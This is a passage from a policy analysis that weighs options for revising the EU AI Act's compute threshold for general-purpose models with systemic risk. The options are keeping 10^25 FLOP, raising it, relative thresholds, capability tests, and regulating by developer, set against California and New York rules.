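| Test capabilities | Released if tests replace compute | Covered | Covered | Yes to add tests, doubtful to drop compute |
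| Regulate by developer | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer | Covered if the developer is large | No |

Keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP would preserve a rule that everyone knows and spare companies from redoing compliance work built around it. It would also keep the early, checkable measure that Heim and Koessler favour.

The objection to keeping the threshold is that the tier grows every year and takes in more models far below the state of the art, which the Commission must follow under Article 51(3). If the Commission wants to keep the number, its decision would be easier to defend if it published an explanation of why no change is necessary. No such explanation is publicly known.

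**Raising the threshold to 10^26** is legally the simplest change, because it replaces one figure with another. It would also bring the EU into line with the two American states that have legislated. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report in *Beyond FLOPs* that California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both start at 10^26 FLOP. A developer selling in all three places could then apply the same threshold. However, a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI companies prohibits certain transactions above 10^25 FLOP.

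However, the change would have exempted some of the strongest models of mid-2025 from the systemic-risk obligations, and the relief would last only about a year and a half because training compute keeps growing. It would also widen the exemption for open-source developers. A provider that publishes a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP under a free licence must now document it for the regulator and study its systemic risks. Under the higher threshold, it would have to do neither unless the Commission designated the model.

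Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers might stop training just short of any such threshold to avoid regulation, leaving their models more prone to error than necessary. This incentive is probably weak for the leading companies, which compete on capability, and stronger for a company whose model would only slightly exceed the threshold.

Tying the threshold to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models roughly constant, and old models would drop out as the largest run grew. If it were set at a tenth of the largest known run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

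The main difficulty is legal certainty, since the threshold would depend on a competitor's compute, which the leading companies rarely publish. The threshold might even change in the middle of a training run. The Commission could avoid this by announcing a fixed number once a year, which would be close to the regular reviews that Erben and colleagues propose. But each announcement would be a separate delegated act with its own objection period, so the number would already be out of date when it took effect. If training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, the largest run roughly doubles in six months. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would therefore be about 1/21 of it if the act took effect six months later, and about 1/100 by the time the next year's act replaced it. The Commission could compensate by setting a higher threshold, but it would then miss more models at the start.

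A single delegated act that wrote the formula into Article 51(2) would be faster. But it is doubtful that the power to "amend the thresholds" covers replacing a number with a formula, and a company regulated on the basis of an unpublished figure would have good reason to challenge it in court.

**Testing capabilities** is the only option that handles both the weak and the efficient model correctly, and it comes closest to the Act's own definition of the tier. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) similarly criticises the compute thresholds, regarding such one-dimensional numbers as a significant departure from the technologically neutral approach on which the Act was built.

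The objections to tests are mainly practical. A provider cannot run them before the model exists, so the Commission would learn of a dangerous model later than it does now, or would have to rely on forecasts. Good benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Leading models were already solving over 90% of the HumanEval problems in 2024, and a test that every model passes cannot distinguish between them. The study for the Joint Research Centre recommends replacing the tests every six months, which is as long as the objection period for a single delegated act can last. The Commission would therefore have to lay down the method in the act and leave the choice of tests to the AI Office, which would give companies less certainty. A provider near the threshold would also benefit from a low score, although it would want a high one to advertise.

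Industry is divided between the accuracy of capability tests and the certainty of a compute threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* accepts compute as an imperfect proxy for now, since providers have to track it anyway, for instance to calculate energy use. It finds benchmarks too unsettled to rely on fully and suggests offering a capability test as an option alongside compute. If providers could choose between the two, weak models above the threshold would be exempted, but capable models below it would still not be covered, because their providers would have no reason to choose the test. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize compute but also insist on clear lines, because they think a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty.

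Combining the compute threshold with published tests would meet some of these objections. Compute would still determine who has to notify before training, and the tests would then remove weak models from the systemic-risk category and add strong ones below the threshold. Article 51(3) appears to allow both changes in one delegated act. Bengio reportedly supports something similar, a revised threshold with a rebuttal. The combined approach depends on the criteria that the Commission postponed in February 2026.

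**Regulating by developer** would mean identifying the companies capable of building dangerous models rather than the dangerous models themselves. A company might come under the rules because of its revenue, research spending or total compute, and its duties would then cover everything it develops. There are few such companies, and their number has grown much more slowly than the number of models, so the AI Office could get to know each of them. Security and incident reporting, two of the four duties in Article 55, concern a company's practices at least as much as any one model.

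California has adopted part of this idea. All developers of models above 10^26 FLOP have some duties there, and those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a company-wide safety framework. The revenue test exempts small companies from the framework requirement regardless of the price of compute.

A pure revenue test would cover the efficient model if a large company had trained it, but not if a start-up had. It would also cover the weak model if it came from a large company, even though that model adds little risk. A company could also avoid the test by moving its research into a smaller subsidiary, unless the law counted the whole group's revenue. New York's law, as the governor signed it in December 2025, treats small developers differently. It combines a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a compute cost above $100 million, and also covers models distilled from a model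 that meets both conditions. It would cover the efficient model if it had been distilled from a covered model, but not if its strength came from better algorithms.

The Commission could not use a delegated act to move the systemic-risk duties from models to companies. Article 51 classifies models, and Article 55 attaches its duties to each model in the systemic-risk tier. Changing this would alter an essential part of the law, so the Commission would have to propose a new amending regulation, a few months after Parliament and the Council finished the last one.
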